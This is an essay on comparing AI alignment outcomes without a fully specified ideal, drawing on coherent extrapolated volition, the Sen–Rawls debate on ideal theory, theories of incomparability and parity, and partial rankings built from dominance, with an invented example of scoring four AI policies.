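# Ranking alignment outcomes without first specifying the ideal they approximate

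## What the ideal is and when it is missing

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. People who work on it often describe success in terms of an ideal, such as the future humanity would choose if it had all the facts and unlimited time to think, and judge real policies and futures by how close they come to it. Nobody has fully stated such an ideal, and there are reasons to doubt that anybody could. This raises the question of whether we can say that one AI policy or future is better than another if we cannot say what would be best.

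"Ideal" has two meanings here. The ideal outcome is the best possible future or state of society. The ideal standard is the fully worked-out set of values that would judge every outcome correctly, whether or not anyone can state it. More generally, a standard is any one complete way of ranking outcomes, such as a precise moral theory or a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for better. We can have one ideal without the other. If adding one more happy person always makes a future better, the standard is clear but there is no best future, just as there is no largest number. Conversely, a host may know a guest's favourite dish without knowing how the guest ranks the rest of the menu.

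The distinction matters because an argument can show that one kind of ideal is unnecessary without showing that the other is. The economist Amartya Sen argues that we can compare two societies without a picture of the perfect one. His argument is about ideal outcomes, and someone who accepts it still needs values of some kind to make the comparison.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known ideal standard in writing on AI is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should start by working out what humanity would want if it were better placed to know what it wants. In his simplest case, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who gives him box A respects his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which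 is what Fred would have asked for had he known where the diamond was. The extrapolation here takes a single step, but the distance between decision and volition would be enormous if Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers and the question were how to write the code of a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's formula for covering that distance has several clauses. We imagine people who know more, as Fred does once he learns where the diamond is, and who think faster, which he takes to include thinking better. We also imagine them as more the people they wish they were. Fred may want to kill Steve out of hatred but sincerely believe that hatred never justifies killing. If he would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded, his volition does not include killing Steve. We also imagine people who have grown up further together, since nobody forms their views alone. The AI acts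 only where the resulting wishes converge and support one another. The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself: a desire counts only if its owner would want it to count, and the procedure can rewrite or replace itself if the extrapolated people would prefer something else.

Yudkowsky named three problems he expected in extrapolating what people would want. "Spread" is unpredictability in what a person would come to want, "muddle" is self-contradiction, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Coherence depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. He also thought the AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a specific outcome, though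 he made this rule optional before he finished the document. If humanity's volition was too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, presents CEV as the ideal thing to do with an AI that one could align perfectly, and as far too difficult for a first attempt. It also covers cases where people's extrapolated wishes agree only in part. If nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would still differ over pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. In a remark that the Alignment Forum's page on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reproduces, Yudkowsky explains that the AI should act only on the coherent parts and, where there are several possible endpoints, keep acceptable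 options open. So even the leading proposal for an ideal standard doesn't predict that all wishes will cohere, and allows that the standard may leave some questions unsettled.

### Undefined, contradictory or out of reach

An ideal standard may be undefined because there are many ways to idealize a person and they lead to different values. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) raises this worry about the view that something is valuable, relative to a person, if and because that person would favour it after some process of idealization. This would not be a problem for a robot with "maximize paperclips" written into a slot in its program, because we could make it cleverer and check that the slot stayed the same. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot. Their desires, beliefs and habits of thought are tangled together, and idealization turns them into values. We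 therefore cannot pick the right idealization by checking that it preserves the person's values.

One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Reading it could be an education or a kind of brainwashing, and her later verdict can't settle which, because she would call it an education either way. Another example is "galaxy Joe", a descendant of Carlsmith with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe prefers a world of tiny flowing mirrors, which compute something the present Joe cannot understand, to a world of happy puppies. He may have seen something precious or he may have gone wrong, and on the view in question there is no independent truth about value to check him against.

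Carlsmith looks for a privileged procedure in the facts, in a person's present attitudes, and in their idealized attitudes. The facts alone do not supply one. The order in which someone learns them may change the views they end up with, and if no fact now settles how to weigh two conflicting ends, adding all the other facts need not help. Present attitudes do not obviously supply one either, because people are torn about what they would like to become, and some would endorse a procedure that locked in their own ignorance. Appealing to idealized attitudes is circular, and the resulting person's approval is weak support for the procedure, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing. Idealization also has no natural stopping point. If the standard is what ten copies of Joe would conclude after a thousand years, it could equally be what a hundred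 copies would conclude after a billion.

Different idealizations might still all arrive at roughly the same place, as Carlsmith grants, and nobody can run the experiment to find out. But the claim that each person has one ideal standard depends on this convergence, which is only a hope. Yudkowsky conceded in 2004 that different starting procedures might settle at different self-consistent endpoints, and said he would accept any of them that made a nice place to live. That seems to require some way of recognizing a nice place to live other than the procedure itself.

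For groups, the rule for combining people's wishes is another choice. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to one such rule. Under that rule, delegates for each person bargain, and if they fail to agree, a random one becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Failure to agree then gives the others a 1% chance of −100 and a 99% chance of at most +1. The average is slightly below zero, so they would do better to hand over every resource in exchange for being left unharmed. A different fallback would lead to a very different future, even with the same people and the same wishes.

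The idealized selves still agree on some things, however. Carlsmith thinks that none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, and that doing either would therefore be a mistake for him, even if no single self has the final word.

A standard can also be missing because what we require of it is contradictory. Another of Carlsmith's characters believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the cases. He can keep any two of these beliefs but not all three. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, a collection of papers they edited, describe a larger case from population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different people.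 Start with ten billion people who have excellent lives. A much bigger population whose members are each very slightly worse off, with more well-being in total, seems better. The same seems true of the next step down, and the next. If "better" is transitive, meaning that whatever is better than a better thing is better still, we arrive at what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: some enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than the ten billion. Each step looks right and the destination looks wrong. (Impossibility theorems in this field prove that no ranking can meet certain whole lists of attractive conditions.)

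In practice, a contradiction among requirements tends to become an ambiguity, because dropping any one of them may restore consistency and people disagree about which to drop. We can also still judge some things to be good or bad for a person whose values contradict each other. Arbital's example is a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits those preferences, but the person certainly prefers a pizza that is not poisoned.

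Finally, an ideal standard might be well defined but out of reach, usually because it would take too much computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that many decisions people face are too computationally demanding to solve optimally, so people rely on rules of thumb. Working out what billions of people would think after years of growth and argument would be far harder. But this obstacle is a matter of degree, and more computing power can produce a better approximation.

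Strict uncomputability is a different obstacle. A problem is uncomputable when no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. An ideal standard might be uncomputable in this sense if we defined it as the verdict that an endless process of reflection eventually settles on. A machine could run the reflection and report the latest verdict, which might be the final one, but no general method exists for telling whether it will change again. By contrast, the question of what ten copies of Joe would conclude after a thousand years is finite. Given a complete description of Joe and his circumstances, and a computable physics, the answer is computable, but computing it would take more computing power than anyone has. CEV's advocates want their ideal to be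 computable in principle too. According to Arbital, the programmers must give the AI a computable question and not merely the word "right".

### Complete and partial rankings

There may be no single ideal standard, in which case a ranking may not cover every pair of outcomes. The basic relation in a ranking is "at least as good as". If x is at least as good as y, but y is not at least as good as x, then x is better. If each is at least as good as the other, they are equally good. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are unranked. A complete ranking has no unranked pairs, while a partial ranking may have some but is still transitive, as any consistent ranking is.

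A utility function always gives a complete ranking, because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most alignment work inherits this feature without much discussion. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model by fitting a single numerical reward to people's choices between outputs. If some of the values involved do not trade off at any definite rate, the reward still ranks every pair of outputs, which hides the places where those values don't determine a ranking.

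Being unranked is different from being equally good, but the two are easy to confuse because in both cases neither option is better. Philosophers distinguish them with the small-improvement test. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) describes Patricia, who is choosing between life as an artist, with creative freedom and no boss, and life as a banker, with financial security and regular travel. Neither life seems better for her. An extra $1,000 in salary would make the artist's life better than it was. If the two original lives were equally good, the better-paid artist's life would also be better than the banker's. It does not seem to be, so the original lives were not equally good.

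When two options are exactly equal, any small advantage makes one better, but unranked options can stay unranked despite many small advantages. Suppose one AI policy leaves people freer and another protects them from more harm, and we cannot rank them. Slightly reducing the administrative cost of one will probably not let us rank them. Being unranked is also not transitive. The banker's life is unranked against both artists' lives, even though one artist's life is plainly better than the other's.

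### What a gap in a ranking might be

The test is evidence against equality, but it does not show why the comparison fails. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the same pattern of judgments would appear if "better than" were merely vague. A gap can be read in at least three ways, which have different implications for the ideal standard.

On the most conservative reading, we are ignorant: one of Patricia's lives is better, or they are equal, and we cannot tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, an entry by Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh, reports a linguistic argument that would support this reading. It holds that, for any comparative, one of two things must always be at least as tall, heavy or good as the other. Andersson and Herlitz observe, against the ignorance reading, that further study does not seem to be what people lack in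 such cases. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose in wartime between caring for his mother and joining the Free French, would not have found the answer by asking an expert. This is some evidence against the ignorance reading, but not decisive, because there may be facts that nobody can find out.

The philosopher John Broome holds that gaps are cases of vagueness. His chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection begins by comparing a reddish orange with colours ranging from pure red to bluish purple. Some are definitely redder than the orange, some definitely are not, and those in between are borderline cases. Broome treats a vague term as having many precise versions, called sharpenings, and counts a statement as definitely true only if it is true on all of them. In Patricia's case, some sharpenings of "better" rank the artist's life higher and others rank the banker's higher. An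 extra $1,000 changes the ranking on a few sharpenings but not all, so it does not settle which life is better.

Broome once gave a general argument that vagueness leaves no room for any other kind of gap. It relied on his "collapsing principle": if x is definitely not better than y, but it is not definite that y is not better than x, then y is definitely better than x. Luke Elson's example of a traveller who cares only whether a country is large has since persuaded him that the principle has exceptions. The formal case now rests mostly on an observation about degrees. As the banker's life improves, it ought to come gradually nearer to being better than the artist's. Vagueness explains this, because the banker's life is better on more and more sharpenings, whereas on the rival view improvements within a certain range make no difference to the comparison. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive.

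Ruth Chang, in the same volume, objects that vagueness is the wrong sort of thing to explain a hard choice. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and nothing is left to find out. But stipulating that banking is a better career than interior design leaves open which is better. Defenders of the vagueness view reply that this reaction is only unease about the high stakes. Chang answers with the example of a teacher who has to decide which of two children's finger paintings is more beautiful. Little depends on the decision, yet a stipulation still does not settle it. The objection seems strong against the idea that the vagueness is only in our words, but it is less clear that it works against someone who expects stipulations about value to feel different from stipulations about baldness.

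The remaining possibility is that the gap is real, so that even when all the facts are known, neither option is at least as good as the other, and this is definite. Many philosophers call such options incomparable. Chang thinks that some of them are comparable by a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose there is a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang finds it implausible that one small step along a single dimension could turn comparability into incomparability, so she concludes that Mozart is comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. Critics, including Elson, have replied that this argument seems to resemble the paradox of the heap, in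 which removing one grain never seems to make a difference, yet eventually there is no heap. In the terms used here, two options on a par are still unranked, even if Chang is right that they are comparable.

If gaps in the ranking come from ignorance, there may well be a complete ideal standard, and further inquiry might uncover more of it. If they come from vagueness, there are many precise standards and nothing makes any one of them the correct one, although whatever holds on all of them is definitely true. If the gaps are real, because some outcomes are incomparable or on a par, the full truth about value is a partial ranking, and even a perfectly informed AI would find no complete standard to approximate.

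## Whether judging one outcome better requires knowing the best

Political philosophers face a version of this problem when they ask whether we can say that one society is more just than another without first working out what a perfectly just society would be like.

John Rawls thought that we need to describe a perfectly just society before we can judge real ones. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asked which principles people would choose to live under if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor, or what talents they would have. His answer, roughly, was that everyone should have the same basic liberties, and that inequalities of wealth and position are acceptable only if they benefit the people who are worst off. In the perfectly just society, nearly everyone accepts and follows these principles, under reasonably favourable conditions. Rawls considered real institutions unjust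 to the extent that they depart from that society without good reason. He also wanted the ideal to serve as a long-term target for reform. This use is separate from judging institutions, because a series of small improvements might lead away from the best society we could reach, even if we can recognize each improvement without knowing the ideal.

### Sen's two mountains

Amartya Sen rejected Rawls's starting point in a 2006 article and developed his argument over the next few years. In the lecture *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2008) compares two versions of the United States. One is the country as it was, with more than 40 million people lacking medical insurance. In the other, everyone has insurance but all the country's other problems remain. Neither is perfectly just, so a theory that describes only perfect justice cannot distinguish them, even though they clearly differ substantially in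 how just they are.

Sen makes the same point with mountains. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world does not help us decide whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley, and we could decide that without having heard of Everest. In the lecture he also mentions a choice between a Picasso and a Dalí, and in his 2009 book, also called *The Idea of Justice*, he adds that being told the *Mona Lisa* is the perfect painting would not help us choose. Sen also notes that the people who campaigned against slavery in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries did not believe that abolition would make the world perfectly just, and they did not have to agree on what a perfectly just world would look like.

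Sen argues that knowing the ideal society would not be enough to rank the others either. A society can fall short in its liberties or its distribution of wealth, and in several ways within each, and a description of the ideal does not include weights for adding up these shortfalls. An option can also be closer to the ideal and still be worse. Sen gives the example of a drinker who prefers red wine to white, but prefers either to a blend of the two, even though the blend is more like red wine than white wine is.

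As Estlund (2016) observes in *Just and Juster*, perfect equality is easy to define but degrees of inequality are not. If three people share 100 coins, a split of 0, 50 and 50 brings the richest person closer to an equal share than a split of 20, 20 and 60 does, but leaves the poorest further from one. By the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, 20, 20 and 60 is more equal. Measured only by how much the richest person has, 0, 50 and 50 is more equal. Both measures rank perfect equality first.

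The mountain example suggests that we can compare outcomes without an ideal outcome. Sen also argues that there may be no single ideal standard for comparing them. In his example, three children are quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. A utilitarian, who wants the most happiness overall, will tend to favour Anne, an egalitarian will favour Bob and a libertarian will favour Carla. Sen thinks that none of their arguments is baseless, and that impartial people may therefore never agree on what perfect justice is. Even if they agreed on many particular comparisons, these might not identify a best option. Pairwise comparisons are sure to do so only if the ranking meets certain conditions, for example that it is complete and transitive and covers a finite number of options.

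### Three ways in which the ideal might come first

Some comparisons do depend on an ideal, so the mountain example does not settle the dispute. In Estlund's example, one sample of water is purer than another only in the sense that it is closer to being completely pure. Justice might be like height or like purity, and we need further argument to find out which.

*Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory* (Barrett, 2026), a survey of the debate, approaches this question through a story that Charlie Chaplin once lost a Chaplin look-alike contest. The story, which may not be true, is funny because the judges should rank contestants by how far their appearance deviates from Chaplin's, and Chaplin does not deviate from himself at all. Barrett calls this way of ranking an "ideal deviation" structure. On the corresponding formula for justice, society x is more just than society y exactly when x is closer than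 y to ideal justice along some relevant dimension.

If the formula is correct, the ideal might come first in any of three senses. It has epistemic priority if we cannot know which of two societies is more just until we know the ideal, in the same way that a judge who had never seen Chaplin could not rank the contestants in a Chaplin look-alike contest. It has explanatory priority if it is part of what makes one society more just than another, whether or not we need to know it to tell which is more just. It has methodological priority if the best way to develop a theory of comparative justice is to work out the ideal first.

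Rawls did not claim epistemic priority, which critics often attack and easily refute, since people can see that abolishing slavery is an improvement without having a theory of perfect justice. He thought we should revise our judgments about the ideal and about particular cases in light of each other, and he treated the injustice of slavery as a fixed point that any acceptable theory has to accommodate.

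Explanatory priority is harder to dismiss, and methodological priority seems to follow from it. We can judge easy cases, such as slavery, without a theory. For harder cases we presumably need a general principle, and if the true principle mentions the ideal, we should find out what the ideal is. One could reply that general principles are of little use in ethics and that we should reason from case to case instead. Barrett sets that reply aside and argues that the ideal has no explanatory priority.

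### The dilemma

We can set out Barrett's argument in six steps:

1. The ideal has explanatory priority only if the deviation formula is the correct principle of comparative justice.
2. The formula gives no ranking until we say along which dimension to measure deviation.
3. That dimension either is something that fundamentally matters to justice, such as freedom or the absence of oppression, or it is not.
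4. If it is not, the formula will rank some societies wrongly.
5. If it is, we can rank societies along that dimension directly, and the ideal is redundant.
6. So the ideal has no explanatory priority, and the argument from there to methodological priority fails too.

Step 4 rests on the problem of the second best from economics. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when a market cannot meet every condition for efficiency, meeting more of the remaining conditions does not always make it more efficient. A polluting monopoly is a common example. Efficiency requires competition and requires firms to pay for the damage they do. If nobody can make them pay, breaking up the monopoly may make the market less efficient, because competing firms would produce more and pollute more.

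The same thing happens outside economics. Barrett imagines a drinker whose ideal is gin and tonic. If she can't have one, she may prefer rum and coke to either rum and tonic or gin and coke, although rum and coke is the only one of the three that shares no ingredient with her ideal. Similarly, if everyone in the ideally just society obeys the rules, that society needs no institutions to compensate victims of injustice. If we abolished ours, our society would resemble the ideal more closely in that respect but would be less just.

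The redundancy objection is that we don't need an ideal to compare outcomes. Suppose the ideal society contains no oppression, and one society is more just than another when its level of oppression is closer to the ideal level. To apply this principle, we need a way of adding up different kinds of oppression. Once we have that, we can simply say that the society with less oppression is more just. It is closer to the ideal because it has less oppression, not the other way round.

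The ideal can also become redundant earlier, when we choose it. In *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, Wiens (2022) describes a theorist who starts with an "evaluative standard", a list of the things that matter, such as personal liberty and material well-being, and how important each is. The theorist applies this standard to various imagined societies and calls the best one ideal, but could have applied it to real societies from the start. Wiens adds that the standard has to be distinct from the principles it selects. If we used Rawls's two principles to choose the ideal society, the winner would of course satisfy them, and this would give people who doubted the principles no reason to change their minds.

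Step 5 has one exception, which matters for AI. An ideal at one end of a dimension is redundant, because "closer to the ideal" just means "more" or "less", but we need the ideal when it lies somewhere in the middle and departures in both directions are bad. If 20 degrees is the best temperature for a room, we cannot say whether 17 or 22 is better without referring to 20. Barrett calls this a "sweet spot" criterion and considers it a very peculiar principle for justice, since it would mean that a society could have too little oppression. In *Deviating from the ideal* (2022), he surveys the criteria that philosophers have proposed and finds no examples.

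### Replies on behalf of the ideal

Some defenders answer the second-best problem by describing the ideal differently. Ben Laurence compares the ideally just society to a body with an excellent immune system, not to one that never meets an infection. On this account, the ideal society has institutions for correcting injustice, so abolishing our own such institutions would not bring us closer to it.

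This deals with the example, but there are two difficulties. First, if the ideal is meant to be a standard of perfection and not a realistic goal, a society with some wrongdoing seems less just than a society with none, however good its courts are. (Philosophers disagree about how far human weaknesses should limit an account of perfect justice.) Second, we add courts to the ideal because we already know that a society like ours would be worse without them. If each repair to the ideal relies on a comparison of that kind, the ideal does not explain the comparison.

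Other defenders keep the ideal as it is and change the measure. A society with courts differs from the ideal in its institutions but may be closer to it in its level of oppression, and they hold that this is the closeness that counts. This is a better reply because it works for any second-best problem. Whenever resemblance gives the wrong ranking, we can conclude that we were measuring the wrong kind of resemblance. Defining a society's distance from the ideal as the amount by which it is less just would guarantee the right ranking but explain nothing. A measure that does explain something has to track what fundamentally matters, which leads to the redundancy objection. It seems to us that the two replies cannot rescue explanatory priority unless someone produces a plausible version that avoids both problems.

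Ingrid Robeyns made a more direct case for the ideal in *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (Crooked Timber, 2010). She pointed out that improving an unjust society takes more than comparing pairs of societies. We also have to decide, for example, how to weigh different principles of justice and whether to sacrifice one generation for later ones. Robeyns believed that these decisions require a theory of perfect justice.

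Judging one outcome better than another requires more than a list of pairwise verdicts. Weighing principles requires a set of weights, but these belong to the standard, not to the description of the best society. Wiens gives a reason to think that the description would not be a reliable source of weights either. Where inequality is vast, it may be right to restrict certain freedoms to reduce it, but the same restrictions would be wrong in a society of rough equals. The right trade-offs in an ideal society may therefore be wrong in ours, and we would have to study our own circumstances directly to find out. Sacrificing one generation for the next is a stronger example, but it seems to concern the ideal more as a target than as a measure.

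Barrett accepts a more modest reply, that the ideal is relevant to comparing societies even if we don't need to know it first. If we are confident that race would have no influence on anyone's prospects in a perfectly just society, any acceptable principle for comparing societies has to be consistent with that, but many principles are. Two people may share this ideal and still disagree about whether a programme that favours members of a disadvantaged race makes an unequal society more just. Barrett also points out that a conception of the worst possible society constrains our principles in the same way, as do historical examples and science fiction. Any confident judgment about justice is evidence about which principles are right, and judgments about perfection do not appear to be especially good evidence.

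The case against the priority of the ideal seems strong but not conclusive. It depends partly on there being no convincing sweet-spot principle, and Barrett says he has not ruled out every way of giving ideal theory a special role.

### Whether the argument carries over to alignment

We do not have a description of the best possible future with AI, but if Barrett is right, this is less of a problem than it looks. Suppose we know that what matters is how long and how happily people live. Then we can compare two AI policies by their likely effects on people's lives, and a picture of the best future would add nothing to the comparison. Such a picture might even mislead us. Perhaps the best future has no restrictions on who may build powerful AI systems, because everyone in it is trustworthy. It does not follow that lifting such restrictions today would be an improvement.

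So the argument applies to ideal outcomes but not to ideal standards, because it assumes that we already have a standard. Both forms of the redundancy objection start from basic values and show that we can apply them directly, without referring to the ideal. Sen's example also assumes a standard, since we can compare Kilimanjaro with McKinley without referring to Everest, but we do need to know what height is.

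Philosophers of justice can often take a standard for comparing outcomes for granted. They broadly agree that freedom, equality and welfare matter, even if cases like Sen's flute example show that they disagree about the weights. In alignment, that standard is often missing. Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition because he did not think anyone could write down a list of basic values and hand it to a superintelligence. Advice to apply the basic values directly is not much help to someone who doubts that they can be listed.

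We might hope to repeat the argument one level up and show that an ideal standard is redundant too. Under the deviation formula, one AI would then be better aligned than another when its values are closer to the ideal ones, and we would again have to choose how to measure closeness.

Resemblance gives bad results here as well. Imagine an AI that can bring about any of 1,000 possible futures and ranks them exactly as the ideal standard does, except that it puts the worst future at the top. It is wrong about only 999 of the 499,500 pairs of futures, so it agrees with the ideal on 99.8% of comparisons, but it will bring about the worst future. Another AI puts the best future at the top and the others in random order. It is wrong about roughly half of all pairs, but it will bring about the best future. The example is artificial, but it shows that an AI's values can be very close to ours by a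 natural measure and still be disastrous to act on.

The alternative is to measure what fundamentally matters, which is presumably how good the resulting futures are. In the case of justice, the ideal became redundant at this point because the measure alone was enough to rank the options. But here "good" means good according to the ideal standard, so the measure is the ideal standard, and we cannot keep one and discard the other.

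Alignment also has the kind of sweet spot that Barrett could not find in theories of justice. If people's idealized values give freedom a certain weight, an AI can go wrong by giving it more or less. Judging AIs is then like judging a Chaplin look-alike contest, with humanity's values in place of Chaplin. The comparison fits especially well with the view, examined by Carlsmith, that something is valuable for a person because their idealized self would favour it. On that view, the ideal standard has explanatory priority by definition.

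Even in a look-alike contest, though, a judge who knows only that Chaplin had a small moustache may be able to rank some contestants. Similarly, suppose an AI chooses whichever option has the highest weighted sum of freedom and safety, with weight w on freedom and 1 − w on safety. If we don't know the correct w but are sure it is at least 0.5, we can still conclude that an AI with w = 0.5 will never choose worse than one with w = 0.2. Where their choices differ, the first AI gives up some safety for more freedom, which is worthwhile at a weight of 0.5 and even better if freedom deserves more weight. But we cannot rank an AI with w = 0.2 against one with w = 0.9, because the second will do better if the correct weight is close to 0.9, while either might do better if it is 0.5.

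The redundancy objection also applies to ideal standards to a limited extent. Choosing between two procedures for idealizing people requires some reason to prefer one, such as Yudkowsky's test of whether the result is a nice place to live. We can apply the judgments we use in that test directly to outcomes, without running either procedure. These judgments are unlikely to amount to a complete standard, but they are available now.

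### Verdicts on particular pairs

Without a standard to apply, our most useful judgments are confident verdicts about particular pairs of outcomes. For example, a world in which nobody is a slave is better than an otherwise similar world in which many people are. We are more certain of this than of any theory that would explain it, which is why Rawls used such judgments to test theories. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people make judgments of the same form, though usually about much smaller matters. They choose the better of two outputs without having to say what the best output would be.

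People can agree on verdicts like these even when they disagree a good deal about standards. Measured from sea level, Everest is the highest mountain. Measured from the base, Mauna Kea in Hawaii, which is mostly under water, is higher. But McKinley is higher than Kilimanjaro on both measures, so people who disagree about which mountain is the highest can still agree about this pair. If we measure from the centre of the Earth, however, Kilimanjaro is higher than McKinley, because it stands near the equator, where the planet bulges. So whether we can rely on a verdict depends on which standards we are prepared to take seriously.

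People may also agree on a verdict for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorized", and Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, argues that they offer a way to make progress over time when people cannot agree on a complete ideal. In AI policy, a libertarian and a utilitarian might support the same ban on a dangerous system, the libertarian because the system threatens people's rights and the utilitarian because it would cause suffering. They would not have to settle whose underlying theory is right.

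Besides ranking outcomes, we can judge some of them unacceptable. Estlund argues that a purely comparative theory cannot support such judgments. With only a ranking, we can say that slavery is less just than the alternatives but not that it is unjust, because the ranking doesn't mark where injustice begins. He thinks that theorists who give up these judgments discard useful evidence for no good reason. This seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Sen says. We can draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes without describing the best one, and wherever we are confident about the line, we can rank everything above it over everything below it.

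But judging which of two outcomes is better does not require judging how much better it is, and we often need to know how much when success is uncertain. Estlund's example is a campaigner who wants to stop judges from accepting gifts from parties to their cases. She might instead work on a cause where success is guaranteed but the improvement would be half as large. She should carry on if her chance of stopping the gifts is above 50% and switch if it is below. With only a ranking of the outcomes, she would not know that one improvement is half as large as the other, so she could not use her chance of success to decide.

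Confidence is also easier to justify in familiar cases. Wiens's point about trade-offs was that what is right in an ideal society may be wrong in ours, and the same reasoning should make us wary of applying present judgments to very different futures. Our views about how much privacy to give up for security come from a world with human police officers, and may be a poor guide to one where an AI could watch everyone at almost no cost. The judgment that people should not be slaves will probably hold in most futures that still contain people, but we can't say with confidence whether galaxy Joe's flowing mirrors are better than happy puppies.

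## Partial rankings built from dominance and agreement

We can build partial rankings of policies and futures the way we ranked McKinley above Kilimanjaro, by relying on the comparisons on which different standards agree. We choose a set of standards and count x as at least as good as y exactly when every standard in the set ranks x at least as high as y. If at least one of them also ranks x strictly higher, we count x as better. If one standard ranks x higher and another ranks y higher, we leave the pair unranked.

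This is the intersection method, which Amartya Sen used in his work on inequality in the 1970s. In the earlier example of three people sharing 100 coins, a split of 20, 20 and 60 is more equal than 0, 50 and 50 by the Gini coefficient but less equal by the richest person's share, so that pair is unranked. By both measures, 0, 0 and 100 is less equal than either of those splits, so we can put it last without deciding which measure is right.

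The resulting ranking is always transitive. If every standard ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then every standard ranks x at least as high as z, because each of them is transitive itself. Adding another standard to the set may remove a verdict that x is better than y, but it can never reverse one. (Under certain conditions we can also run the construction backwards, from a partial ranking to a set of utility functions.)

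If each standard is one person's preferences, the method gives Pareto dominance, under which one option is better than another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. The standards can also be criteria such as safety and cost. One option is then better than another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one.

### Four AI policies

Suppose a government has to choose one of four policies on advanced AI. Slow restricts development heavily, Staged permits each step only after the previous one has been tested, Fast removes most restrictions, and Closed lets a single company develop AI quickly and in secret. Officials score each policy out of 10 for safety, for material benefit and for how much room it leaves to correct mistakes later. The scores are invented. The last three columns give each policy's weighted average when one criterion has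 half the weight and the other two have a quarter each.

| Policy | Safety | Benefit | Correction | Half on safety | Half on benefit | Half on correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8 | 3 | 7 | 6.5 | 5.25 | 6.25 |
| Staged | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.25 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| Fast | 3 | 9 | 4 | 4.75 | 6.25 | 5 |
| Closed | 2 | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 |

Dominance ranks only one of the six pairs. Fast beats Closed on all three criteria, but in every other pair each policy is better on at least one criterion. Slow, Staged and Fast are all maximal, so the government can use dominance only to rule out Closed.

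We can rank more pairs if we put limits on the weights. Suppose everyone agrees that each criterion should carry at least a quarter of the weight. This still permits infinitely many weightings, but we need to check only the three extreme ones in the table, because every other permitted weighting is a mixture of them. For example, 40% on safety, 35% on benefit and 25% on correction is 60% of the first plus 40% of the second. Slow's score under it is 6, which is the same mixture of 6.5 and 5.25. So a policy that is ahead at all three extremes is ahead under every permitted weighting.

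Four pairs are now ranked. Staged beats Fast at all three extremes, though only by 6.5 to 6.25 when half the weight is on benefit. Slow, Staged and Fast all beat Closed. Slow is ahead of Staged when half the weight is on safety but behind it when half is on benefit, so these two remain unranked, as do Slow and Fast. Only Slow and Staged are therefore maximal. We have eliminated two policies without specifying the correct weights, but we can't yet choose between the remaining two.

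These results are more fragile than the dominance result. If each criterion had to carry at least 30% of the weight, every pair would be ranked and Staged would come first. The weights also mean nothing until we decide how much a point on each scale is worth. If officials marked benefit out of 20, doubling the scores, Closed would beat Slow by 9 to 6.75 with half the weight on benefit, and we could no longer rank that pair. Rescaling doesn't affect dominance, which uses only the order of the policies on each criterion. Whoever chooses the criteria, scales and weights therefore has a good deal of influence over the ranking.

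The standards can also be different ways of combining the same criteria. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) describes a content moderation system that must decide whether to censor a post containing "Napalm Girl", a war photograph of a naked child. Censoring the post respects norms about protecting children but suppresses a historical document, so neither option dominates. One rule counts the considerations in favour of each option, and leaving the post up wins by two to one. Another compares only the most decisive consideration for each option, and the two options come out equally bad. If we take only these two rules seriously, leaving the post up is better, because it wins under one and ties under the other. Baum and Slavkovik themselves stress that choosing a rule is already a moral decision, and that developers who defer to people's preferences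 still have to choose a rule for combining those preferences.

### Why more criteria rank fewer pairs

If a government keeps adding criteria in order to be careful, dominance soon ranks almost none of its options, because an option that is better on the existing criteria may be worse on a new one.

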